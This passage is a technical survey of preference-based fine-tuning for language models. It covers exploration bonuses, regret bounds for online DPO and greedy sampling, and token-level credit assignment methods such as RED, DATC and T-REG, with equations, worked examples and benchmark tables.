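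$$b(x,y,y')=c\,\sqrt{\psi^{\top}V^{-1}\psi}$$

where c sets the scale. This is essentially the quantity that ActiveDPO uses to choose pairs for judging. DEPO puts it inside the bonus instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}+b(x,y,y')\right)\right]$$

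Suppose the policy estimates that two new responses are each exactly as good as the sampler's response. The first differs from the sampler's in a way that many past comparisons have tested, so its b is 0.32, while the second differs in an untested way, so its b is 1. Their optimistic chances of beating the sampler's response are 58% and 73%, so the bonus favours the second.

The total shortfall, measured in win probability, again grows in proportion to √T, or more slowly when the collected pairs differ in many ways. But the bound grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards, so DEPO lacks SE-POPO's main theoretical advantage.

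In three rounds on the same Llama 3 model, DEPO scored 41.56 on AlpacaEval 2.0 (reported spread ±0.60), compared with 40.13 for SE-POPO's bonus, 38.23 for XPO and 36.14 for DPO. Its win rate on new prompts similar to the training prompts was 74.1%, compared with 72.5% for DPO. The pairs it collected also covered the space of representations more evenly. When test cases replaced the judge, DEPO solved 18.8% of medium-difficulty programming problems, compared with 14.5% for DPO and 15.2% for XPO. On hard problems, the three were within 1 point of each other.

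### A bonus that cancels out

Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that the usual theory behind these bonuses does not produce optimism. In that theory, the reward model maximises its fit to the judgements plus a multiple of the value, and the policy then maximises the reward minus the KL penalty. They prove that this yields the same policies with or without the bonus.

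The proof follows from the relation between rewards and policies. Once the reward is written in terms of its best policy, the bonus becomes, up to constants, the average of π/π_ref over the reference model's responses. That average is

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=1$$

whatever the policy, so the bonus is a constant. With some other penalties, it does harm. If forward KL, which swaps the roles of the two models in the divergence, replaces the usual KL penalty, the bonus becomes the average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference model's responses. Maximising that makes the policy imitate the reference model.

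SELM, XPO and VPO avoid this objection because their code uses a different term, the average of −log π over familiar responses. Li and colleagues describe this as the result of approximations and adaptations that do not extend beyond the KL penalty. That is a little harsh on VPO, whose derivation identifies the problem of adding a constant to every reward and introduces the calibration policy to remove it. SELM's derivation similarly subtracts the reward of a reference response. The objection is decisive against the uncalibrated bonus, but it does not show that the published losses have no effect.

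Their correction starts from a condition that any optimistic bonus should meet: the more often past policies have sampled a response, the less the bonus should raise its probability. In practice they use the reference model to stand in for those past policies. The general exploratory bonus (GEB) that meets this condition is

$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u\,f'(u)-f(u)\big]$$

where the function f defines the penalty and u can be any decreasing function of π(y|x) that stays above a fixed threshold. Under the KL penalty this reduces to the average of u. The simplest choice gives the average of −π. Its slope with respect to the probability of a response is −π_ref, which is −0.90 for A and −0.01 for C, so it pushes A down 90 times as hard as C. To avoid making good responses less likely, the researchers apply the bonus only to rejected responses.

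They compared the bonuses over three rounds on two models. The table gives win rates against the starting model under the KL penalty.

| Method | Quantity averaged in the bonus | Llama-3-8B-SFT | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 73.11 | 78.42 |
| Uncalibrated bonus | Constant | 73.11 | 78.42 |
| SELM | −log π | 74.19 | 77.56 |
| XPO | −log π | 72.40 | 79.71 |
| VPO | −log π, calibration responses | 71.61 | 78.57 |
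| GEB | −π | 74.34 | 81.00 |
| GEB | 1/π | 74.76 | 80.00 |
| GEB | arctanh(1 − π) | 74.98 | 79.71 |

All three GEB versions beat DPO on both models, by 1.2 to 2.6 points. Their lead over the best earlier bonus is smaller, at most 0.8 points on Llama and 1.3 on Mistral. According to Li and colleagues, SELM and XPO have the same bonus, yet their scores differ by about 2 points, in opposite directions on the two models, so differences of 1 or 2 points are weak evidence for one formula over another. The order also changed with the test. The arctanh version was best on Llama in this table but scored 24.90 on AlpacaEval 2, below DPO's 25.72, while the −π version scored 28.27.

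The other penalties test the theory more directly, because the theory predicts that the uncalibrated bonus will do harm when combined with them. The bonus lowered the win rate by 1.2 to 3.6 points in three of the four cases and raised it by 0.6 points in the fourth.

The gain was larger on mathematics problems that the starting model seldom solved. Li and colleagues took a set of 17,000 problems and removed about 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts. A program checked the answers, and each training pair had one correct and one wrong response. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts at a test problem was correct.

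| Method | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.8% | 57.8% | 23.2% |
| GEB, −π | 92.8% | 64.6% | 28.2% |
| GEB, 1/π | 93.0% | 65.8% | 29.5% |
| GEB, arctanh | 92.8% | 64.6% | 29.4% |

The gains of 5 to 8 points on the two harder sets are consistent with a bonus helping most when good responses are rare. The filter was fairly loose, though, since a model that solves a problem 30% of the time still fails twice in a row about half the time. Counting the best of 16 attempts also rewards variety directly, and a user who reads a single answer may not notice that variety. A learned reward model may also wrongly give high scores to the unfamiliar responses that a bonus encourages, a risk that checking answers with a program avoids.

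## When deliberate exploration is needed

Exploration bonuses have brought small gains on chat benchmarks and larger gains on problems the starting model rarely solves. Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO without a bonus can stay far from the best policy for a number of rounds exponential in 1/β, while Wu and colleagues prove that an online method without a bonus learns quickly. Both theorems are correct despite their apparent conflict, and comparing them shows when ordinary sampling is enough.

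The usual measure is *regret*, the total shortfall over T rounds of learning:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\big]$$

Here J is a policy's average true reward minus its KL penalty, π\* is the best policy by that measure, and π_t is the policy in round t. If the shortfall J(π\*) − J(π_t) stays at 1/8, regret grows in proportion to T and reaches 125 after 1,000 rounds. If the shortfall in round t is 1/t, regret is about 7.5 after 1,000 rounds and only 14.4 after a million, so it grows on the order of log T.

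### A good response that never appears

Xie and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt and two responses, an ordinary one with reward 1/2 and a better one with reward 1. The reference model gives the better response with probability exp(−1/(8β)), which is 8% at β = 0.05 and about 1 in 268,000 at β = 0.01. The learner has only two candidate policies, the reference model and the best policy.

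Online DPO draws both responses from the current policy, which starts as the reference model. When β is small, nearly every pair therefore compares the ordinary response with itself. Such a pair has the same DPO loss under both candidates, and the proof assumes that the learner then keeps the reference model. There is a roughly 37% chance that the better response does not appear in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds and that the shortfall is at least 1/8 in all of them. This formula gives about 6 rounds at β = 0.05 and 134,000 at β = 0.01.

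XPO's bonus would break the tie the other way, because it favours the policy that gives the ordinary response less often. The learner would then try the better response almost at once. With more candidate policies, some would favour bad responses, and the learner would need judgements to rule those out.

### Why plain sampling can have low regret

The online method that Wu and colleagues study uses the plain reward estimate, as their offline method does. In each round it compares one response from the resulting policy with one from the reference model, then refits the reward to all the comparisons so far. They call this *greedy sampling*, although the policy still chooses responses at random. For rewards between 0 and 1 under the Bradley-Terry model, their proof gives a regret of at most

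$$\frac{4}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\cdot d\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}$$

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The *eluder dimension*, d, measures roughly how often a new response can surprise a learner whose estimates fit everything it has seen. With β and d fixed, regret grows only as log T.

This bound also applies to the two-response problem and is consistent with the failure there. At β = 0.01, a shortfall of 1/8 per round over 134,000 rounds gives a regret of about 17,000, far below the bound, which is more than 10⁸⁹.

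As in the offline theorem, the exponential factor arises because the best policy can make a response at most exp(1/β) times as likely as the reference model does. So if the best policy gives a response at least half the time, the reference model gives it at least once in 2·exp(1/β) samples on average. The best policy would seldom give a rarer response, even an excellent one, so missing it adds little regret.

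| β | Rounds for which online DPO can fail | Factor in the greedy bound | Samples per appearance, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theorem does not apply | 80 | 5 |
| 0.25 | Theorem does not apply | 130,000 | 109 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 44,000 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 10⁹ |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 8 × 10⁸⁹ | 5 × 10⁴³ |

(The last column is for a response that the best policy gives half the time.)

At β = 1 there is little to explore, because the reference model already produces anything that the best policy produces often. At β = 0.01, neither theorem guarantees that sampling will work in a reasonable time. The gap between the second and third columns is very large, so the theorems do not show at which β deliberate exploration becomes necessary.

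The offline theorem does not show whether the exponential factor is necessary. The two-response problem suggests that online greedy sampling cannot entirely avoid an exponential factor, because it would get stuck in the same way if it also kept the reference model when there was a tie. But the necessary factor could be much closer to exp(1/(8β)) than to exp(2/β).

In simulations by Wu and colleagues with six possible responses and β = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than methods with a bonus. They also ran greedy sampling at β = 1/2 and 1/3, but didn't run the bonus methods at those values. All three values are above 0.18, where the theorem about online DPO begins to apply.

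### What a bonus does to the bound

Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, analyse a simpler problem with K possible responses and a numerical reward after each choice. Their learner raises the estimated reward of a response seen n times by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(TK/\delta)}{n}}$$

and then applies the usual formula for the best policy. Regret is of order (K/β)·log²T when β is at least √(K/T), and of order √(KT) when β is smaller, ignoring some logarithmic factors. They also prove nearly matching lower bounds.

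With a bonus, the bound therefore grows in proportion to 1/β, instead of exponentially, as the KL penalty weakens. With three responses and 1,000 rounds, the threshold √(K/T) is 0.055, and changing β below that value hardly affects the bound. The formula is no use for language models if K counts every possible text, but it gives some guidance when responses fall into a few distinct kinds.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension from the bound for greedy sampling. For numerical rewards, this leaves a factor of exp(2/β) where the comparable bound for a method with a bonus has d. Ignoring logarithms, greedy sampling has the better guarantee when exp(2/β) is less than d, which requires β above about 0.29 if d is 1,000. Wang and colleagues find a similar trade-off for preferences. These comparisons are between upper bounds, so a method with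 a worse bound may still perform as well.

### Learning only which response is best

Some teams generate several responses and keep the one the reward model scores highest. They need the right response to come first, and the exact probabilities of the others matter less. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) evaluates only the top-ranked response, using *temperature-zero regret*, which is the true reward of the best response minus that of the response the fitted reward ranks first. The learner still collects comparisons by sampling from its KL-regularised policy.

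Kang proves that the expected total of this regret stays below a constant, however many rounds the learner runs. In the offline version, with responses drawn from the reference model, the expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

Both results require the best response to have a clearly higher reward than the others. If its reward is 0.3 above the next best and every estimated reward is within 0.1 of the truth, it ranks first and the regret is zero. The chance of a larger error falls exponentially as comparisons accumulate, so the expected regrets have a finite sum. But the policy's probabilities may never be exactly right, so the ordinary KL-regularised regret can keep growing.

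All three groups assume that the true reward, or the best policy that follows from it, is among the candidates the learner can fit. If it is not, the error may level off above zero, and regret will then grow in proportion to T. The assumption could easily fail when judges have different tastes that no single score can represent.

Kang's margin assumption is stronger than it first appears, because it applies to every candidate reward, not just the true one. The two-response problem violates it, since keeping the reference model corresponds to a reward that is equal for both responses. Language also contains many near-ties, such as two wordings of the same answer. Kang argues that users may not reliably distinguish responses whose rewards are very close. Choosing the slightly worse wording would also lose little reward, so near-ties limit where the theorem applies more than they hurt the method's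 performance.

The best response must also have support under the reference model, meaning that the model can produce it. Language models can produce almost any text, so this condition is easily met, but the constants in the guarantee grow as the best response becomes rarer. If two candidate rewards differ only on a response that the reference model writes once in a million samples, pairs sampled from that model will almost never distinguish them.

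A weak KL penalty makes the online constant much larger. For pairwise comparisons, the constant includes a factor of exp(8B/β), where B is the furthest that any candidate reward lies from its average under the reference model. In the running example B is at least 1.89, so the factor is at least about 4 million at β = 1 and 10²⁶ at β = 0.25. The bound on the total can therefore be far too large to be useful.

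In Kang's simulation, regret fell almost to zero well before round 100 for β = 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The simulation did not test a case where the best response is rare, because the reference model gave each of the six responses equally often. Kang had also searched for a problem in which the best response led by at least 0.2 for every prompt.

### What the starting model can already write

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count generated responses separately from judgements. They measure coverage by the largest ratio, over all responses, of the best policy's probability to the reference model's. This is roughly the number of samples the reference model needs to produce a high-reward response by chance. In the running example, the ratio is 6 at β = 1 and 84 at β = 0.25.

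Exploration can make the number of judgements needed independent of the coverage ratio, but Foster and colleagues prove that it cannot do the same for the number of responses the learner must generate. In their hardest case, only one of many responses is good. The learner can find it by searching through the possible settings of the policy, which takes a number of samples exponential in the number of features, or by sampling from the reference model until it appears. Any method that judges only a small fraction of the possible responses must therefore generate a number of responses that grows with the coverage ratio or exponentially with 1/β, whichever is smaller.

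They also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few judgements and keeps the number of samples polynomial in this ratio. It has two phases:

1. The reference model writes many pairs of responses. The algorithm requests judgements only when a pair's features differ enough from those of the pairs already judged. The number of judged pairs stays limited, however many the model writes.
2. The algorithm fits a reward and uses it to accept or reject new samples from the reference model, so that the accepted ones follow an improved policy. Where the judged pairs leave the reward too uncertain, it ignores the estimate. It then collects judgements of the accepted responses and refits the reward.

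The number of judgements depends on the number of features, the reward range, β and the accuracy required, but not on coverage. Poor coverage still costs computing time, even after training, because each response from the final policy can require a number of reference samples roughly proportional to the coverage ratio. (The analysis uses numerical rewards, but Foster and colleagues say that the algorithm readily extends to preferences.)

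Bonuses added to the training loss, such as XPO's, have a different computational problem. In theory, XPO can learn from few judgements, but its loss is non-convex, so finding the minimum may be hard. Xie and colleagues expect this to get harder as β shrinks. Foster and colleagues prove that a method cannot always run in polynomial time if it needs few judgements and explores only with policies from the family it is training. Their proof uses policies that are linear in fixed features, which corresponds to training only a language model's last layer. The result is for the worst case, so a bonus may still work well on a particular task.

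### Deciding whether to add a bonus

A team can start by comparing β with R, the range of the rewards. Multiplying all the rewards and β by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged, so β matters only relative to the size of the rewards. Foster and colleagues note that online DPO already uses judgements efficiently when R is less than β.

The team should then estimate p, the fraction of the reference model's responses that are good enough. It can sample a few hundred responses to typical prompts and have people read the most promising ones. If none of n responses is good enough, p is probably below 3/n. Finding a good enough response takes about 1/p samples on average, and a random pair contains one with probability about 2p.

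The table applies this to the running example, where the rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, and to a version in which the reference model almost never writes C. The last column gives the loss in the objective (reward minus KL penalty) if the learner's reward estimates are correct for A and B but no higher for C than for A.

| Reference model gives C | β | Best policy gives C | Loss if the learner misses C |
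|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 6% | 0.04 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.25 | 84% | 0.45 |
| 1 in a million | 0.25 | 0.05% | 0.0001 |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 75% | 0.11 |

In the first row, C hardly matters, so ordinary sampling is enough. In the second, C matters a great deal but is easy to find, since a set of 300 samples has a 95% chance of including it. Getting 50 comparisons between C and another response would take about 2,500 random pairs. The team does not need a bonus, whether judgements are cheap or expensive. If they are cheap, it can use ordinary online tuning, which will produce C more often as the policy improves. If they are expensive, it can generate about 5,000 responses, which should include about 50 copies of C, and choose which pairs to have judged.

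In the third row, the learner has low regret despite missing C, but only because β is too large for the best policy to use C. If the team wants C, it has to lower β before exploration can help.

At β = 0.08, missing C reduces the average reward minus the KL penalty by only 0.11, but it reduces the average reward itself from 1.75 to 1.00. Ji and colleagues warn that a method with low KL-regularised regret may not do as well on reward alone.

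This last case is the one that needs deliberate exploration, but it is also where exploration is hardest. Finding C by chance takes about a million samples for a single prompt. A bonus might work if moving away from A leads the model towards C, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will do so efficiently. Fine-tuning the starting model on a few demonstrations of C is probably more reliable. If that raised C's frequency to 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 samples would have a 95% chance of including it.

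## Dividing one reward among the tokens of a response

A judge or reward model assesses a whole response, and ordinary training applies that assessment to every token. GRPO, for example, gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a wrong date in an otherwise good answer becomes more likely along with the rest. Other samples eventually correct this, because answers with the right date score slightly higher on average. But the samples differ in many other ways, so it takes a lot of them to measure the effect of one date.

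The most direct remedy is to ask people which parts of a response are good or bad. Zeqiu Wu and colleagues did this in 2023, and according to *SCAR* (2025), their labels on individual spans of text gave better results than one score per response. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that such labels take a lot of work to collect. Most later methods therefore estimate the value of each part from judgements of whole responses.

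### Rewarding each change in score

Suppose a reward model can score a partial response after each token the policy writes. It scores the prompt alone at 0, and its scores after each of the four tokens, in order, are 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. The simplest way to divide the reward is to give each token the change in score it causes.

| Token | Score before | Score after | Token reward | Total reward from this token on |
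|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The token rewards add up to the final score, 0.8. Policy-gradient methods usually scale a token's update by the total reward from that token on, because a token can't affect rewards that came before it. Let s_t be the score after t tokens and T the length of the response. Without discounting, the intermediate scores cancel:

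$$\sum_{k=t}^{T}(s_k-s_{k-1}) = s_T-s_{t-1}$$

Ordinary training would scale all four updates by 0.8. The division instead subtracts the score of the text before each token, so that score acts as a baseline. It doesn't depend on which token comes next, so on average the subtraction has no effect on the update:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi}\big[s_{t-1}\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]=s_{t-1}\nabla\sum_{y_t}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=s_{t-1}\nabla 1=0$$

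The subtraction can still change how noisy the updates are. Suppose only the last token remains to be written, and the policy is equally likely to write "good", which earns a final score of 0.8, or "fine", which earns 0.6. Suppose also that each token has its own adjustable score. The table shows the update to the adjustable score of "good" after each outcome.

| Prefix score subtracted | Update after sampling "good" | Update after sampling "fine" | Average |
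|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 1.40 | −1.30 | 0.05 |

A prefix score of 0.7, the average of the two outcomes, removes the noise entirely, but a badly wrong score makes the noise several times worse. Dividing the reward this way therefore helps only to the extent that the prefix scores predict the final ones. A good critic, the network that PPO uses to estimate its baseline, would already remove much of the same noise.

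This division is a case of *potential-based reward shaping*, an older reinforcement learning technique. Shaping adds Φ(text after the token) − Φ(text before it) to each token's reward, where the potential Φ can be any function of the text so far. (With discounting, the first term must be multiplied by the discount factor.) Here Φ is the prefix score, which drops to zero once the response is finished. According to *SCAR*, Ng and colleagues showed that shaping can shorten training without changing the best policy. Shaping therefore cannot correct for a reward model that gives the wrong responses higher scores.

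### Prefix scores from an ordinary reward model

A reward model computes an internal vector at every token but normally turns only the last one into a score. RED, the method that Li and colleagues propose, applies the same output layer to all of the vectors. One pass through the reward model then yields every prefix score, with no further training, and the token reward is

$$\tilde r_t=r(x,y_{\le t})-r(x,y_{\le t-1})$$

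In the paper's illustration, a response that begins "Yes, Walter Elias Disney was indeed the original creator" scores 0.8, and "Yes" receives the largest share of that score.

Li and colleagues added RED to PPO for question answering and for summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the tuned models' responses with those of the starting model. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses.

| Task | Model | PPO: wins / losses | PPO with RED: wins / losses |
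|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | LLaMA-7B | 33.5 / 31.5 | 59.5 / 20.5 |
| Questions | LLaMA3-8B | 38.0 / 25.5 | 44.5 / 31.5 |
| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5 / 22.0 | 33.5 / 28.5 |
| Summaries | LLaMA-7B | 56.5 / 41.5 | 65.5 / 32.5 |
| Summaries | LLaMA3-8B | 79.0 / 19.5 | 78.5 / 21.5 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5-7B | 61.5 / 30.5 | 67.0 / 23.0 |

The learned reward was higher with RED in all six rows, but GPT-4's verdicts were less consistent. They showed a clear benefit from RED in three rows. In question answering with the two newer models, RED's wins and losses both increased by about the same amount.

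Results were also mixed when the researchers used one reward for helpfulness and another for avoiding harm. With PPO, RED raised the share of safe responses or left it unchanged. With RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE whose baseline comes from other samples, RED raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 but cut the share of safe responses from 44% to 37%.

Li and colleagues also added random noise to the token rewards and adjusted the last one to keep the total the same. Training with the noisy rewards still did better than training with a single final reward, which they take as evidence that the division need not be optimal. This fits the derivation above, because noise unrelated to the text doesn't change the average update. The result also means that good performance doesn't show that the token rewards are accurate.

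The main objection to RED is that a reward model learns from comparisons of finished responses, so its training doesn't teach it to score unfinished ones sensibly. If it gives all unfinished text a low score, most of the reward goes to the last few tokens. RUDDER, a 2019 method that divides rewards by the same formula, avoids this problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as training a separate model to predict the final result from partial sequences.

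*SCAR* uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, to make credit less dependent on word order. Suppose the first segment alone would score 0.2, the second alone 0.4, and both together 1.0. Crediting each segment with the change in score when it is added in text order gives the first 0.2 and the second 0.8. The Shapley value averages these changes over both possible orders, which gives 0.4 and 0.6. This seems fairer when two parts depend on each other, but it requires the reward model to score text with pieces missing from any position.

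### Attention and gradients

A reward model also contains clues about which tokens affected its final score. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses its attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each token when it computes the score. Each token receives

$$\alpha_t\,r(x,y)$$

on top of the original reward, where α_t is the token's attention weight. If the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 and the score is 0.8, the shares are 0.08, 0.08, 0.48 and 0.16. Attention weights are never negative, so a wrong date in a good answer still earns a positive share, and possibly a large one if the reward model paid close attention to it.

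*SCAR* describes this method as a form of potential-based shaping that preserves the best policy. But the attention weights come from the finished response, so an early token's share can depend on later tokens, and when it does, the baseline argument fails. Suppose the second of two tokens determines the score, but the first receives all the attention. An algorithm that credits each token only with the rewards from that token onward would get no signal about the second token from these shares. Adding the original reward back restores some of that signal.

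In Li and colleagues' tests, attention credit usually did worse than plain PPO. On question answering with LLaMA3-8B, it won 28.0% of comparisons with the starting model and lost 52.5%. (These tests come from the developers of a competing method.)

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, use gradients instead. Their method, DATC, estimates whether making a sampled token more likely would raise the reward. It works backwards through the reward model to find how the score would change if the policy shifted probability between candidate tokens at position t. This gives a vector g_t with one entry per token in the vocabulary. A second vector, k_t, is the direction that makes the sampled token more likely. Their inner product, d_t, is the token's credit. DATC uses it to reweight the response's advantage A:

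$$d_t=g_t^{\top}k_t,\qquad \tilde A_t=A\,T\,\frac{\exp(A\,d_t/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(A\,d_k/\tau)}$$

The weights always average 1, and the temperature τ controls how unequal they are. If three tokens have credits of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 and τ = 1, their weights in a good response with A = 1 are 1.52, 0.92 and 0.56, so training reinforces the first token most. In a bad response with A = −1, the order of the weights reverses, so training suppresses the third token most. Unlike a baseline, these weights can change the average update.

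In one training response, DATC gave a very high weight to the word "accurately" where the answer corrected "Greek Empire" to "Ancient Greece". In another, the policy named Google even though the clues did not identify it, and DATC applied most of the suppression to the word "Google".

Hu and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen3-14B-Base after lightly fine-tuning it on demonstrations. P2T, another gradient method, estimates the effect of replacing each token but leaves out the direction of the policy's update.

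| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, equal credit | 37.39 | 28.49 |
| RED | 13.21 | 22.30 |
| P2T | 36.40 | 29.68 |
| DATC | 49.57 | 39.31 |
| DATC, weights shuffled within each response | 32.62 | 26.99 |

The last row is a control that keeps the same set of weights but shuffles them among the tokens. It does worse than equal credit, so at least in this setting, the gain depended on which tokens got the credit. RED scored poorly despite its theoretical guarantee that the average update is unchanged. Inaccurate prefix scores can still make the updates very noisy, and a training algorithm may also rescale or clip the token rewards in ways that the proof does not cover.

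DATC's advantage was smaller elsewhere. On the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B, AlpacaEval rose only from 72.80 to 73.66, with a spread of 1.59 between runs. On the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 21.61 to 27.08. The method added 6% to 9% to total GPU time, and it requires the policy and the reward model to divide text into the same tokens. Its credit is also a local estimate, which may be inaccurate for a change as large as swapping one word for another.

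### Token values inside a DPO model

DPO appears to offer token credit without a reward model. Its implicit reward for a response, β log(π/π_ref), is a sum of one log-ratio per token. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* relates these log-ratios to two standard quantities. Q\*(s, a) is the best total, counting the KL penalty, that the policy can expect after adding token a to text s, and V\*(s) is the best it can expect from s itself. The paper proves that each way of assigning rewards to tokens corresponds to exactly one Q\*, and that a token's reward is Q\* minus the value of the text that follows. For the best policy, the log-ratio is then

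$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

If the reward arrives only at the end, this is the same division by change in score, with V\* as the prefix score.

In the running example, suppose that B and C share a first token, which the reference model writes 10% of the time, and differ in the second. At β = 0.25, the value is 0.89 at the prompt and 1.46 after the shared token, so that token gets a credit of 0.57 in both responses. The second token gets 2 − 1.46 = 0.54 in C and 1 − 1.46 = −0.46 in B. The credits add up to 1.11 for C and 0.11 for B, which are their implicit rewards. B is a decent response, but its second token gets negative credit because C was still available at that point.

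These values are exact only for the best policy. The DPO loss uses only the sum of a response's log-ratios, so the comparisons provide no direct check on how the model divides that sum among tokens.

The log-ratios may also depend too much on wording. Implicit reward models tend to generalise less well than separate ones, and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how they learn. When training raises the implicit reward of one response, the effect on another includes a factor for each pair of token positions:

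$$\big\langle e_{a}-\pi(\cdot\mid s),\; e_{b}-\pi(\cdot\mid s')\big\rangle$$

Here a and b are the tokens at the two positions, s and s′ are the texts before them, and e_a is a vector with a 1 for token a and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the model gives two synonyms a probability of one half each at both positions. The factor is 0.5 if the responses use the same synonym and −0.5 if they use different ones. Training on one wording can therefore lower the implicit reward of an equally good paraphrase. A separate reward model scores a response from its internal vector and does not have this factor.

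*DPO Meets PPO* introduces reinforced token optimization (RTO), which first trains a model with DPO, then runs PPO with that model's log-ratios as token rewards. In *T-REG*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reproduced RTO alongside their own method, which gets token credit from prompts.

### Comparing a better prompt with a worse one

T-REG asks the reference model to rewrite a response in two ways, once to make it better and once to make it worse. The model doesn't actually write either version. Instead, T-REG measures how likely each token of the original response is under the two prompts:

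$$\hat r_t=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x_{\text{better}},y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x_{\text{worse}},y_{<t})}\right)-\tfrac12$$

A token with probability 0.6 under the first prompt and 0.2 under the second gets a credit of 0.25, or −0.25 if the probabilities are swapped. Two passes through the model give the credit for every token.

Zhou and colleagues don't trust these values enough to train on them alone. They keep the DPO loss, which follows the actual judgements, and add a term for both responses in the pair:

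$$-\alpha\,w\sum_t\beta\,\hat r_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

This raises the probability of tokens with positive credit and lowers that of tokens with negative credit. The weight w is large when the policy's implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly, and α sets the overall strength.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard. SimPO is a variant of DPO that does not use a reference model.

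| Method | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B: Arena-Hard | Gemma-2-9B: AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma-2-9B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 26.0 | 22.3 | 51.1 | 40.8 |
| DPO | 47.0 | 35.9 | 68.9 | 58.6 |
| RTO | 49.2 | 37.6 | 67.6 | 63.1 |
| DPO with T-REG | 50.8 | 40.3 | 70.3 | 60.2 |
| SimPO | 52.5 | 33.1 | 73.5 | 63.0 |
| SimPO with T-REG | 53.8 | 34.4 | 74.5 | 64.2 |

RTO beat DPO in three of the four columns. Unlike plain DPO, it also samples new responses during training, so the token rewards may not explain all of the difference. In comparisons where the methods trained on the same pairs, T-REG improved DPO by 1.4 to 4.4 points and SimPO by 1.0 to 1.3 points.

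Further tests on Llama-3-8B compared other forms of the extra term. Imitating every token of the chosen response lowered the AlpacaEval score to 46.0 and the Arena-Hard score to 32.7, both below plain DPO. Using DPO's log-ratios as the token credit gave 49.8 and 36.9. Taking the credit from the prompts therefore worked better than taking it from the log-ratios, mainly on Arena-Hard. With a constant w, T-REG scored 48.0 and 35.1, so the weighting of pairs also accounted for much of its gain.

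There is little direct evidence that the token credit itself is right. Zhou and colleagues show three examples, including a response that wrote a whole word in capitals when the prompt asked for only the first letter. The T-REG model gave this a negative value and the DPO model a positive one. Zhou and colleagues note that no benchmark existed for the accuracy of token rewards.

### Rewards for segments and sentences

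A token may be only a fragment of a word, with no clear value until later tokens complete it. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, therefore train a reward model to score short phrases. The next token is usually easier to predict inside a phrase than at the start of a new one, so their method begins a new segment wherever the starting model's prediction has high entropy.

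The training data are ordinary comparisons of whole responses. The reward model scores each of a response's K segments, and the average enters the Bradley-Terry loss in place of a single score:

$$e(x,y)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}r(s_k,a_k)$$

Here a_k is a segment and s_k is the text before it. During PPO, each segment's reward is split evenly among its tokens. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for reward models trained on different units.

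| Unit of reward | Phi3-mini | Phi3.1-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 18.89 | 14.93 | 16.31 |
| Whole response | 27.05 | 19.39 | 21.20 |
| Token | 27.82 | 22.48 | 23.84 |
| Segment | 31.05 | 26.19 | 25.11 |

Segments did best on all three models. Whole sentences, tested only on Phi3-mini, scored 25.56, slightly below whole responses.

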